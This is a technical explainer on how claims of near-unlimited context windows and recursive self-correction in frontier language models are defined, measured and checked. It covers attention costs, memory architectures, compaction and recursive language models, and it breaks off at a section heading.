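# Claims of near-unlimited context windows and recursive self-correction in frontier AI models, and how they are checked

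## What very long context and self-correction mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. The industry calls the most capable ones frontier models. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. People often claim that the newest models can read enormous amounts of text at once, by some accounts almost without limit, and that they find and fix their own mistakes, over many rounds if needed. But engineers use "context length" and "self-correction" to mean several different things, so a claim that is true under one meaning may be false under another.

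### Tokens, windows and harnesses

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, describes it as a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text the model learned from in training. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would fill about 2,500. The number of words per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to *Claude Context Window*, a software vendor's page that draws on Anthropic's documentation, a million tokens hold roughly 750,000 words on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.8.

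The window normally has to hold the output as well as the input. Anthropic counts every message, document and tool description in a request, plus the answer and the reasoning before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which a user can fill at most 922,000; the other 128,000 are for output. In the experiments behind *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), OpenAI's interface kept returning errors at 320,000 tokens on GPT-5.4-mini, a model with a stated window of 400,000. This is probably because OpenAI sets aside 128,000 tokens for output there too, which would leave only 272,000 for input.

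Long inputs require a lot of computation because of attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes each token. As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains, every token has direct access to all the tokens before it under full attention. The model's stored record of those tokens grows with the input. The attention work grows with the square of the input's length, so an input a hundred times longer needs ten thousand times the work. Much of that work happens during prefill, when the model processes the whole input before it writes its first token.

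Some developers have therefore replaced part of the attention with a kind that needs less computation because it compresses earlier tokens into a record of fixed size. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of its model, lists 69 such layers out of 93. The engineering blogger codepointer notes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that once a sequence passes 128 tokens, a compressed layer can no longer return one token's content unmixed with others. The remaining 24 layers keep full attention.

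Most people use a model through a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores files and decides what goes into each call. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, not for the same model called once. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, or model card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and risks. One of Anthropic's cards has more than a hundred pages on subjects that include invented facts, destructive actions and the evasion of safeguards.

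### Four lengths under one name

The context length on a product page is the accepted length, which is the number of tokens the interface takes before it returns an error. Anyone with an account can verify it in an afternoon, but it is the least informative of the four figures called context length.

A model's context window depends on the length at which the developer trained it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open model, extended its window in four steps from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens, with 50 to 63 billion tokens of training at each step. Most of that text was a sample of the ordinary training mixture, and the rest was long documents and artificial long-context tasks. A training sequence of 262,144 tokens may therefore contain many short documents, which teach a model little about connecting page 3 of a long document with page 600.

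Users care about a model's usable context length, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the largest context at which the model still meets a stated reliability threshold on a defined workload. By this definition, usable length depends on both the task and the threshold. A model may retrieve one fact from 128,000 tokens but fail at a much shorter length on a code change that depends on several files. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, shows the effect of the threshold. It describes two models that were trained on text packed to as many as 163,840 tokens and then given a needle test, which hides one fact in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. At 131,072 tokens, the models found the fact 66.93% and 65.63% of the time, so that length would be usable under a 60% threshold but not a 90% one.

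The last figure describes the whole system, not the model alone. A harness can keep millions of tokens in files and give the model a little at a time, or it can use compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter summary so work can continue past the context window's limit. The amount of stored material then has no fixed limit, but the window never holds all of it at once.

The context-length figures for a single model can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3, which accepts 1,048,576 tokens. *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports from Moonshot's technical paper that the company trained K3 at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens for the main part of its training and at 256,000 to a million only in a late phase. No figure is available for usable length. As of September 2026, IntuitionLabs had found no published score for K3 on a needle test or on RULER,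 a standard set of synthetic long-text tasks, though K3 did lead Moonshot's chosen rivals on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. When Moonshot ran K3 on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, it scored 91.2% with compaction starting at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with the full window. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, but the extra 700,000 tokens of window brought no visible benefit on that task.

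*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports an experiment that provides a figure missing for K3. The researchers trained a model on sequences of 73,728 tokens, then used a technique for stretching position information to run it on inputs of up to 4 million tokens. The model accepted these inputs but scored zero on every sample longer than 2 million tokens. In the same study, a model inside a harness worked on inputs of 2 to 4 million tokens through a context window of 262,144 tokens. The label "four million tokens" would be fair for either system but would describe quite different achievements.

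### Noticing, locating and repairing a mistake

A model self-corrects when it revises its own earlier output and removes an error. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits this into three abilities: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and producing a right answer. Li gave three models, all far behind today's, 500 of the harder problems from a collection of grade-school mathematics, then sent each model's wrong answers back to it. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, yet corrected 43 when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of 168 and corrected 45. Li suggests that a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without identifying the error. So a high repair rate (the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right) is weak evidence that a model can tell when it is wrong. Because Li sent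 back only wrong answers, the experiment did not measure the damage rate, the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong.

Finding an error seems to be a separate difficulty from fixing it. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could fix a mistake when shown where it was, but could not find it themselves. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) starts from that result. Li also gave models hints, but based them on the models' own guesses about which step was wrong, and Claude and GPT-3.5 then made fewer repairs. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models tested, but in the paper's results the third, DeepSeek, rose from 5 repairs to 8 out of 30, numbers too small to support a conclusion either way.

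Where the correction happens also matters. It can happen within a single stretch of reasoning, before the user sees any answer. The method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* has the model write one thought at a time, go back to the first faulty one and try a different continuation. Correction can also happen across turns, when a person or a program asks the model to look again, as Li did, or during an agent's work loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up a piece of training code by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. Each version must pass the same correctness checks.

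The timer and the checks in that loop are external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether its output is right. Correction without such information is called intrinsic. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that researchers insist on the difference because success with outside signals does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes, and because critics have traced some reported gains to experimenters who used the answer key. Chen and colleagues observe that papers on purely intrinsic correction have become rare and that almost every new system relies on an outside signal. A programmer with a good set of software tests can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone who asks for a legal opinion and has nothing to check it against.

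### What "recursive" adds

Recursive self-correction repeats the revision, each round starting from the result of the last. Repetition gives a model more chances to repair an error and also more chances to spoil a right answer. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat every answer as either correct or incorrect and let each round move some answers either way. Write *a* for the share of answers now correct, *r* for the repair rate and *d* for the damage rate. A round adds *r*(1 − *a*) and removes *da*, so it helps only if

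*r*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The more accurate a model already is, the harder this condition is to meet. A model that is right 90% of the time, repairs 20% of its errors (*r*) and spoils 3% of its correct answers (*d*) gains 2 percentage points in one round but loses 2.7. If these rates stay constant, accuracy falls over further rounds towards *r*/(*r* + *d*), here about 87%. Real rates may well change from round to round, and a test that catches bad revisions can push *d* close to zero, which is a large part of the reason for using external feedback.

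Recursive self-*improvement* is a different claim from self-correction, which changes an answer and normally leaves the model as it was. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Chen and colleagues call the two categorically different because a model that fixes its draft works against a fixed outside standard, while open-ended self-improvement also changes the mechanism and the criteria of improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a system to improve its own ability to improve, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly done so.

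Press reports conflate self-correction with recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the sudden popularity of the term "recursive self-improvement" to Anthropic's figures on its own productivity, including the 80% of its code that Claude writes. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) described models "teaching themselves", but also made clear that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision. On the same day, The News International's *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026) said, without that caution, that recursive self-improvement was becoming a reality. The two claims rest on different kinds of evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio,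 2026) discusses an outside review by the evaluator METR that estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Such an estimate doesn't show whether Claude can find the error in a proof it has just written.

### Where the two phrases come from

No frontier laboratory is known to have used the phrases "near-unlimited context" or "recursive self-correction" in its own account of a model. Laboratories give context length as a specific number of tokens, as in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The one customer who mentions "endless context" in that announcement is referring to the data that large production systems generate. Leaks also give figures. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Next AI Model Will Have 'Extreme' Reasoning*, citing an unnamed source, that the coming GPT-5.4 would take up to a million tokens, up from 400,000. Bolder launches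 give figures too. The start-up Refiant advertised 10 million tokens in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

The closest match for "near-unlimited context windows" is in slides from Stanford's *Recursive LM* (2026), which describe recursive language models as handling "near infinite context". In that approach, the long text sits outside the context and the model calls itself on parts of it, so the phrase describes a harness. The closest phrase to "recursive self-correction" is in *MYTHOS* (2026), an unofficial write-up by the pseudonymous bra-khet of the March 2026 leak about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *MYTHOS* describes a "recursive development loop", meaning that one model helps to build the next. That claim is unconfirmed, and it is about self-improvement rather than self-correction. Until a developer adopts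 and defines either phrase, each is best read as someone else's paraphrase.

### What a testable claim has to specify

A claim of either kind can be tested once it specifies the task, the length of the input or of the work, the accuracy that counts as success, the exact model version, the harness and its settings, and the comparison. Settings alone can greatly change a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one unchanged model on 1,319 mathematics problems and varied only the number of tokens it could write. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

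The claim that a model "handles a million tokens" leaves out nearly everything needed to test it. A testable version would be that a specific release of the model, without tools or compaction, correctly answers 95% of a stated set of questions about contracts at 900,000 tokens, and scores no more than two percentage points below its result on the same questions at 9,000 tokens. A claim about self-correction needs to include the repair rate, the damage rate, the number of rounds, and any outside information the model received between rounds. It also needs a matched-compute baseline, which uses the same computing budget for a simpler method, such as a vote among several fresh attempts.

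## The case for models that read millions of tokens at once

One argument for very long context windows is that the parts of some documents depend on one another. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues describe a contract that defines a term on page 2, narrows it on page 12, makes an exception on page 46 and changes it again in a schedule. Similarly, in software, one file may define a function that forty others call, and some rules for using it follow only from how the program fits together. A system that splits such material into pieces and retrieves those most similar to a question may return page 2 without page 46, so the model answers without seeing the exception.

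Ramirez and colleagues work at Subquadratic, a start-up that sells long-context models. They argue that long inputs cost so much to process that developers have built layers of software to split them up and choose which text a model receives, even for tasks that don't divide naturally. They compare this software to earlier hand-built aids in AI, which general methods displaced once computing became cheap enough. Attention is already a learned way of finding relevant text, so they expect models to take over some of the selection. They make exceptions for collections too large for any plausible window, facts that change faster than anyone can update the input, and work that has several distinct stages.

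Dotson (2026) writes in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* that if a company filters its data to suit the questions it expects, it will lack the data to answer others. Still, Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that the company's customers typically use 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million.

An agent's own history is also a long document, full of commands, error messages and abandoned attempts that may matter hours later. The start-up Mirendil (2026) advertises its Fern model's 10-million-token context as enough for days of an agent's work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that a model could in effect keep learning after release, without retraining, by storing new information in its context. It adds that longer contexts would support more reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a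 model improves through trial and reward. But it also warns that longer training runs slow down research, and that very long inputs will need better hardware and algorithms to be affordable.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a larger window adds. It has 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours, such as reconstructing the first detection of gravitational waves from the raw data. ByteDance's researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. Both versions used the same harness and could keep files and notes outside the window. Even so, the version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

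A second *EdgeBench* experiment suggests why. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1. An agent evidently gains from what it has already tried, and a larger window is one way to retain it. However, the comparison of window sizes covers only one model in one harness and stops at a million tokens. Moonshot's BrowseComp result is evidence against the need for a larger window in a different kind of work, since compaction at 300,000 tokens did as well as the full window. Perhaps remembering every earlier step matters less for finding a fact on the web than for twelve hours of engineering.

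### Why length is expensive

Longer inputs require more computation and more memory, and the two grow at different rates. Full attention, also called dense attention, makes about *n*²/2 comparisons for an input of *n* tokens, which is 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so doubling the input quadruples the work. FlashAttention, the standard implementation, arranges the calculation so that the chip never has to store the whole table of comparisons, but it still makes every comparison.

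Memory grows in direct proportion to the input. For each token, every layer of the model stores a key, which later tokens match against, and a value, which holds the content they take from it. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for one key and one value, the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation, and the dimension is the number of numerical entries in each key or value. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per entry needs 245,760 bytes per token, or about 0.25 MB. At a million tokens, that is about 246 GB for a single user. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache alone would fill three of them and part of a fourth.

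The formula's result is close to a published figure. The start-up Magic, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, calculated in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, would need 638 H100s per user to store the cache for 100 million tokens. That model has 126 layers and the same heads and dimension as the example above, so the formula gives 51.6 TB, or 645 H100s.

Training needs even more memory, because the system must also keep intermediate results to adjust the model. *Out of the Memory Barrier* describes a training system that keeps the memory used by most of those results constant, which leaves the growing cache as the main bottleneck. The system moves much of the cache to the computer's ordinary memory and applies attention to selected parts of it. With these measures, another 10,000 tokens of context add only 10 MB of overhead when training a model with 7 billion parameters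 (the numbers a model learns).

According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens, so a question about a full context window costs $8 before the model writes anything. The listed 98% discount for cached input would cut the next question about the same text to about 16 cents. A long window is therefore much cheaper to use for an agent that keeps querying one codebase than for someone who loads a new archive each time.

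### Ways to avoid comparing everything

Developers can reduce what a model stores, what it computes, or both. In a history of the subject, Zhang points out that these are separate questions: compressing the cache reduces storage, while sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, mainly reduces computation and usually leaves the cache at full size.

The simplest kind of sparse attention uses a pattern fixed in advance, such as a sliding window, in which each token attends only to its recent neighbours. MIT HAN Lab (2025) found that models break down when their earliest tokens drop out of the window, because they put surplus attention on those tokens. The lab's method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones, and runs stably past 4 million tokens. But the model can't use anything that has left the window, so StreamingLLM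 does process 4 million tokens but would not help with the exception on page 46.

Learned selection avoids that problem by choosing tokens for their content. In DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, a small component called the indexer scores earlier tokens for relevance, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 that score highest. The main attention's work then grows in proportion to the input, but the indexer's grows faster because it still has to score every pair of tokens. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the indexer needs less computation than the main attention below about 52,000 tokens, but that at a million tokens it needs 9.13 petaFLOP (1 petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) per layer, compared with 0.57 for the main attention.

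DeepSeek V4 shortens the text before searching it. One of its mechanisms runs the indexer over compressed stretches of text, and another compresses more heavily and then applies dense attention to the result. Compressing eight tokens into one cuts the later comparisons to an eighth, but doubling the input still quadruples them. These estimates come from a competitor of DeepSeek, but their logic is uncontroversial, and Zhang also notes that selection normally requires scanning all the entries.

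Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group and Westlake University, built another learned selection method into a model with 8 billion parameters. They say a model designed for extreme lengths must read only a small part of the input at a time, be able to reach any position, and keep working on inputs longer than those in its training. StreamingLLM meets the first and third requirements but cannot reach every position.

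Every layer of a recurrent model uses a fixed-size record instead of a growing cache, as most of Kimi K3's layers do, so the memory and the work per token stay constant however long the input is. *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源* (杨, 2026) reports on a recent related system, MemT-1.0-Pro, from the Chinese company MemTensor. The system adds a fixed-size memory to an existing model and cuts storage for a history of 128,000 tokens about 66-fold. MemTensor concedes that some systems that search the original text still do better on tasks that require a lot of detailed evidence. That weakness is hard to avoid because a fixed-size record cannot preserve an unlimited text word for word.

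Some newer designs store what they read in part of the model itself, and keep training that part as they read. A method that NVIDIA describes ran 35 times faster than full attention on 2 million tokens, using models with 3 billion parameters. Google's ATLAS, which works similarly, answered 80% of questions correctly on texts of 10 million tokens, according to *ATLAS, a transformer-like architecture, can process a context window*, while an earlier design called Titans answered about 70%.

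Most of the efficient models in use are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with some full-attention layers that can retrieve exact details. Kimi K3, for example, uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. At any length, these layers do about a quarter of the pairwise work of a model of the same depth with full attention in every layer, so that work still grows quadratically with length. According to erogol, who writes a newsletter on AI papers, K3 also gets its information about word order from the recurrent layers, and so reached a million tokens without the usual stretching of position information.

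MiniMax, another Chinese developer, mixed the two kinds of layer in its M1 model but went back to full attention throughout in M2. Ramirez and colleagues recount that MiniMax's hybrid versions matched full attention on standard tests but fell behind, at larger scale, on reasoning that takes several steps. This is a concern for all the designs that use less computation, because the long window is meant for reasoning across distant passages.

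### Subquadratic's figures

Subquadratic aims to remove the quadratic step altogether. In its Subquadratic Sparse Attention, or SSA, each token attends to a small set of positions chosen by content, and the company states that the choosing, as well as the reading, grows only in proportion to the input. Ramirez and colleagues give these figures for one attention layer:

| Input length (tokens) | Dense attention (petaFLOP) | SSA (petaFLOP) |
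|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| 256,000 | 15.8 | 0.99 |
| 512,000 | 63.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 252 | 3.9 |

By this account, SSA handles a million tokens with the compute that dense attention needs for 128,000. The absolute numbers are less certain. In the same report, a single dense layer takes 54 seconds to process a million tokens on an H100. Performing 252 petaFLOP in that time would require more than four times the chip's peak speed for the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so the table probably covers more than the one layer it names. The ratio of about 64 to 1 between the columns is more credible, since SSA was 56 times faster in the company's separate timing.

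SSA may save so much computation by having each token attend to a fixed number of positions, very roughly 16,000, whatever the length of the input. That would be consistent with SSA matching dense attention in speed near 16,000 tokens and attending to 0.13% of the pairs at 12 million. This number would be ample for a question that depends on a few clauses. It looks tighter for a task such as counting every late payment in an archive, though different tokens and layers can attend to different positions and combine the results.

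The difficult part is choosing the right positions without scanning all of them. Ramirez and colleagues do not disclose how SSA does this, saying the mechanism is outside the scope of their report. Outsiders can measure the model's speed and accuracy on very long inputs, but they cannot examine the algorithm to see whether the selection is linear or what it might systematically miss.

### From 1 million tokens to 10 million

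The leading laboratories have kept their context windows near 1 million tokens. Artificial Analysis lists that window for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are within 5% of it. Willison (2024) recorded that Google was offering a million tokens in a limited preview of Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, along with promising research results at 10 million. Epoch AI put the growth in context lengths at 30 times a year. The stated windows of the largest models have grown far more slowly than that since Gemini 1.5, and the bigger numbers now come from smaller companies.

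Two earlier claims show that an announced window size is weak evidence of what a model can do. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows*, from August 2024, announced LTM-2-mini, a model that could take 100 million tokens, which Magic equated with 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. Magic also published HashHop, a test in which a model has to follow a chain of random strings through a long input. No public release of LTM-2-mini is known, so outsiders could not try it. Meta did release Llama 4 Scout, in April 2025, with a stated window of 10 million tokens, although it had trained the model at a length of 256,000. Companies that hosted Scout offered far shorter windows, and windows of 10 million tokens did not become normal.

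When Subquadratic launched in May 2026, it advertised a window of 12 million tokens. The evidence in its technical report is narrower. The company converted an existing open model with a window of 262,000 tokens, trained it on inputs of up to 2 million, and then gave it 50 needle tests at 12 million, of which it passed 98%. Ramirez and colleagues also mention problems with numerical precision starting at about 8 million tokens. The company's new model, Savant, has a smaller window of 4 million. Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to that length and give feedback before the company went further.

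Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at the full 4 million tokens. RULER tests tracing and aggregation as well as retrieval, so this is a much stronger result than a high score on a needle test. The company lists no rival scores at that length. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over sets of documents of roughly 100,000 tokens, Savant scored 84.5% and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2%. This shows that Savant can reason well over documents, but at a length every model in the table can handle.

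Savant scores lower than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on more practical work, with 52.2% against 64.8% on a test of financial tasks and 66.4% against 71.0% on software engineering. Subquadratic presents Savant as a cheaper model that comes close to the Sonnet class, and the figures broadly support this. A buyer with 3 million tokens of filings would have to choose between somewhat weaker reasoning over the whole collection and stronger reasoning over selected parts, and none of these scores shows which would give better answers.

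Mirendil's Fern has a stated window of 10 million tokens, the same as Refiant's model. 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, reports Mirendil's estimate that this equals 23 MB of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. At Magic's rate of ten tokens per line, it would be a million lines, so buyers cannot use one company's ratio to convert another's tokens into lines of code. When Mirendil announced Fern in October, the model was not yet generally available, but developers could apply for early access. Mirendil promised to release its full long-context results later.

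Mirendil's first scores for Fern were 100% on single needles, 90% on multi-key retrieval, and 45% on multi-hop questions. Multi-key retrieval surrounds the wanted fact with similar decoys, while multi-hop questions require a model to combine facts from different places. The contract with its definition on page 2 and its exception on page 46 is a multi-hop problem, so Fern scored lowest on the task closest to the developers' own argument for long windows. Fern could still be very useful to a programmer who wants to find where a 500,000-line codebase sets a certain value.

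### Why 120 million tokens of "memory" is not a window

The largest current figure is the "120 million tokens of memory" that 0G Labs, an AI and blockchain company, advertises for 0GM-2.0, a 35-billion-parameter model it released on 3 December 2026. The "120 times" in the title of Riley (2026), *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, comes from comparing this figure with the million-token windows of the leading models, although the two numbers measure different things.

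0G Labs built on Memory Sparse Attention (MSA). In *MSA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method with up to 100 million tokens. Before anyone asks a question, their system processes each document separately, averages each run of 64 tokens into a single compressed entry and stores the entries. When a question arrives, the system compares it with the stored entries and picks the 16 most relevant documents, and the model attends to their compressed versions. The model can also name documents it needs. The system then adds their original text to the question, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough to answer.

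By the formula above, an ordinary cache for 100 million tokens would take nearly 15 TB on the small model that Chen, Chen and colleagues used. They estimate that the compressed store takes 169 GB. Their two chips have only 160 GB of memory between them, so they keep the entries needed for searching, about 56 GB, on the chips and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory.

But the model never reads all 100 million tokens at once. The system processes each document separately, so nothing in one document can influence how the model represents another. The model can connect two documents only if the search picks both. The 100 million tokens are the size of the collection being searched, and the closest equivalent to a context window is the handful of documents retrieved from it. The researchers trained the system with only 64,000 tokens of memory. 0G Labs adapted the method to conversations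 and may use other settings, but its model also retrieves what seems relevant from a store.

In one MSA experiment, the average score on four question-answering tests fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5 when the researchers stopped the system from loading the original text. The compressed memory evidently works best as an index to documents that the model then reads in the ordinary way. It is a good index because the model learns to search and to answer in the same training. Across nine tests, MSA averaged 3.76, while the best conventional retrieval system on the same base model averaged 3.37. MSA's accuracy on one set of questions fell by less than 9% as the library grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million.

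Riley reports that in 0G Labs' own comparison, 0GM-2.0 beat Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on seven of ten tests and had the highest overall average. The rivals all used the same retrieval system, while 0GM-2.0 used its own memory. The result therefore compares 0G's memory with a single retrieval system, and a better system might have raised every rival's score.

Some of the rivals may not have needed retrieval. At least four of the ten tests also appear in the MSA paper, where the collections range from 277,000 to 10 million tokens. NarrativeQA, one of the four, has 538,000 tokens in that paper. If 0G Labs used the same version, Fable and Astra could have read the entire collection in a single call.

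The company's largest gain is also hard to interpret. On MuSiQue, which requires a model to connect two to four facts, the score rose from 2.69 with the original method to 4.48 with 0GM-2.0. The new model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the one in the MSA paper, so much of the improvement could come from either a better memory or a more capable reader. Chen, Chen and colleagues also reported a MuSiQue score of 2.21 for their own system, rather than 2.69, which suggests that 0G Labs ran or graded the test differently.

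## The case for memory and recursive calls instead of a larger window

0G's model searches a large store and reads only what it finds. Some researchers think most long inputs should be handled this way, with the text kept outside the model and a short context in each call. On this view, "unlimited context" is a property of the system around a model. Disk space is cheap, and most questions depend on a small part of the stored text, so only that part has to fit in the window.

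Short calls are also cheaper. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on H100 chips and found that each output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### What each method keeps and loses

Suppose an agent has read a supply contract. Page 2 sets a penalty of 2% a week for late delivery, and page 46 waives it if industrial action closes a port. Hours later, a user asks whether the buyer can charge the penalty for a delay caused by a dock strike.

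If the harness uses compaction, the agent may by then have only a summary of the contract. The version in *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps the last few steps word for word, but page 46 is long past. If the summary just says "2% a week for late delivery", the waiver is gone. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. Write *C*(*H*) for the summary of a history *H*. Because a summary holds less than the history, there can be two different histories with

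*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

A contract with the waiver and one without it may produce the same summary, in which case no model can answer the strike question from the summary alone. The loss is permanent if the harness keeps no copy of the original text, as in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), where the summary is the agent's only record of the past and each compaction works from the previous summary.

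The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that if a harness compacts only when the window is nearly full, the model has to work with stale and mistaken text until then, while compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a half-finished step. It is also hard to predict which details a summary will lose, because summaries become less stable in length and content as the context grows, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

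When the harness saves the contract to a file, the loss is not permanent, because the agent can return to page 46 if it has some reason to look. Belcak and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tosses coins. A fixed-size summary eventually cannot hold every result, but a complete log that the agent can search solves the problem. Notes that the agent writes are less safe, since a note that reads "2% a week" omits the same information as the summary.

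To find a passage in a file, the agent can search by keyword or by meaning. Keyword search returns only passages that contain the chosen words, so a search for "strike" misses a clause about "industrial action". Vector retrieval searches by meaning, converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It would probably find the clause, along with irrelevant ones about ports. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for people who enjoy fruit, which should find someone with a "fondness for watermelon" but reject someone who owns a watermelon-scented candle. Neither kind of search deletes any text, so the agent can search again if it suspects that it missed something.

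A helper agent, or sub-agent, receives part of the work in a fresh context and returns a short report. This keeps the main agent's context small, but the report may omit something important. A helper that reads only the first 20 pages misses the waiver, and one that reads the whole contract may still leave it out of the report. The main agent can send another helper to reread the contract as long as the text still exists.

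In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction loses in practice. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Some of the failures probably occurred because the agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, which left little room to redo lost work.

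The losses depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the evidence existed only in the history, the success rate was 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In programming, where the edited files survived, the rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. Some summaries left out facts, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, so the agent stopped too early. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) addresses the second fault by checking whether each entry in a summary comes from a tool's output or from earlier memory, and deleting unsupported reasoning. This check cannot restore facts that the summary left out.

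### How a recursive language model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, a paper they revised in May 2026, combine stored text, search and helper calls in one procedure:

1. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the question and the input's length, but not the input.
2. The model writes code to inspect the input, for example by printing the first ten lines. The harness cuts off long printouts so that they cannot fill the window.
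3. The model writes code to split the input into parts or to pick out passages by keyword.
4. The code calls a model on each part, in a fresh context, and saves the answers as variables.
5. The model writes code to combine the answers. It can repeat any step, and finally returns either a written answer or the contents of a variable.

The model can return a variable as its answer, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in one call. The recursion depth is 0 if the model has the Python session but cannot call other models, and 1 if it can call ordinary models. At depth 2, the models it calls get their own sessions and can make further calls.

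One of the paper's examples is a counting question about a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions. The answer to each belongs to one of six categories, such as a number, a place or an abbreviation, but the list does not show which. The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, has to determine whether the category "description and abstract concept" is more or less common than "numeric value". It prints the first lines, which each contain a date, a user number and a question. No keyword reliably reveals the category, so it writes a function that sends the questions to a model in batches of 30 for labelling. The code counts the labels in the two categories and compares the totals. The model correctly answers "less common", at a cost of $0.38.

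The counting code printed in the paper stops after about 1,000 questions, although the instructions forbid estimates. Unless another step covered the rest, the answer was based on a third of the questions. That is enough to identify the largest category when it is well ahead, but not to give an exact count.

### OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs

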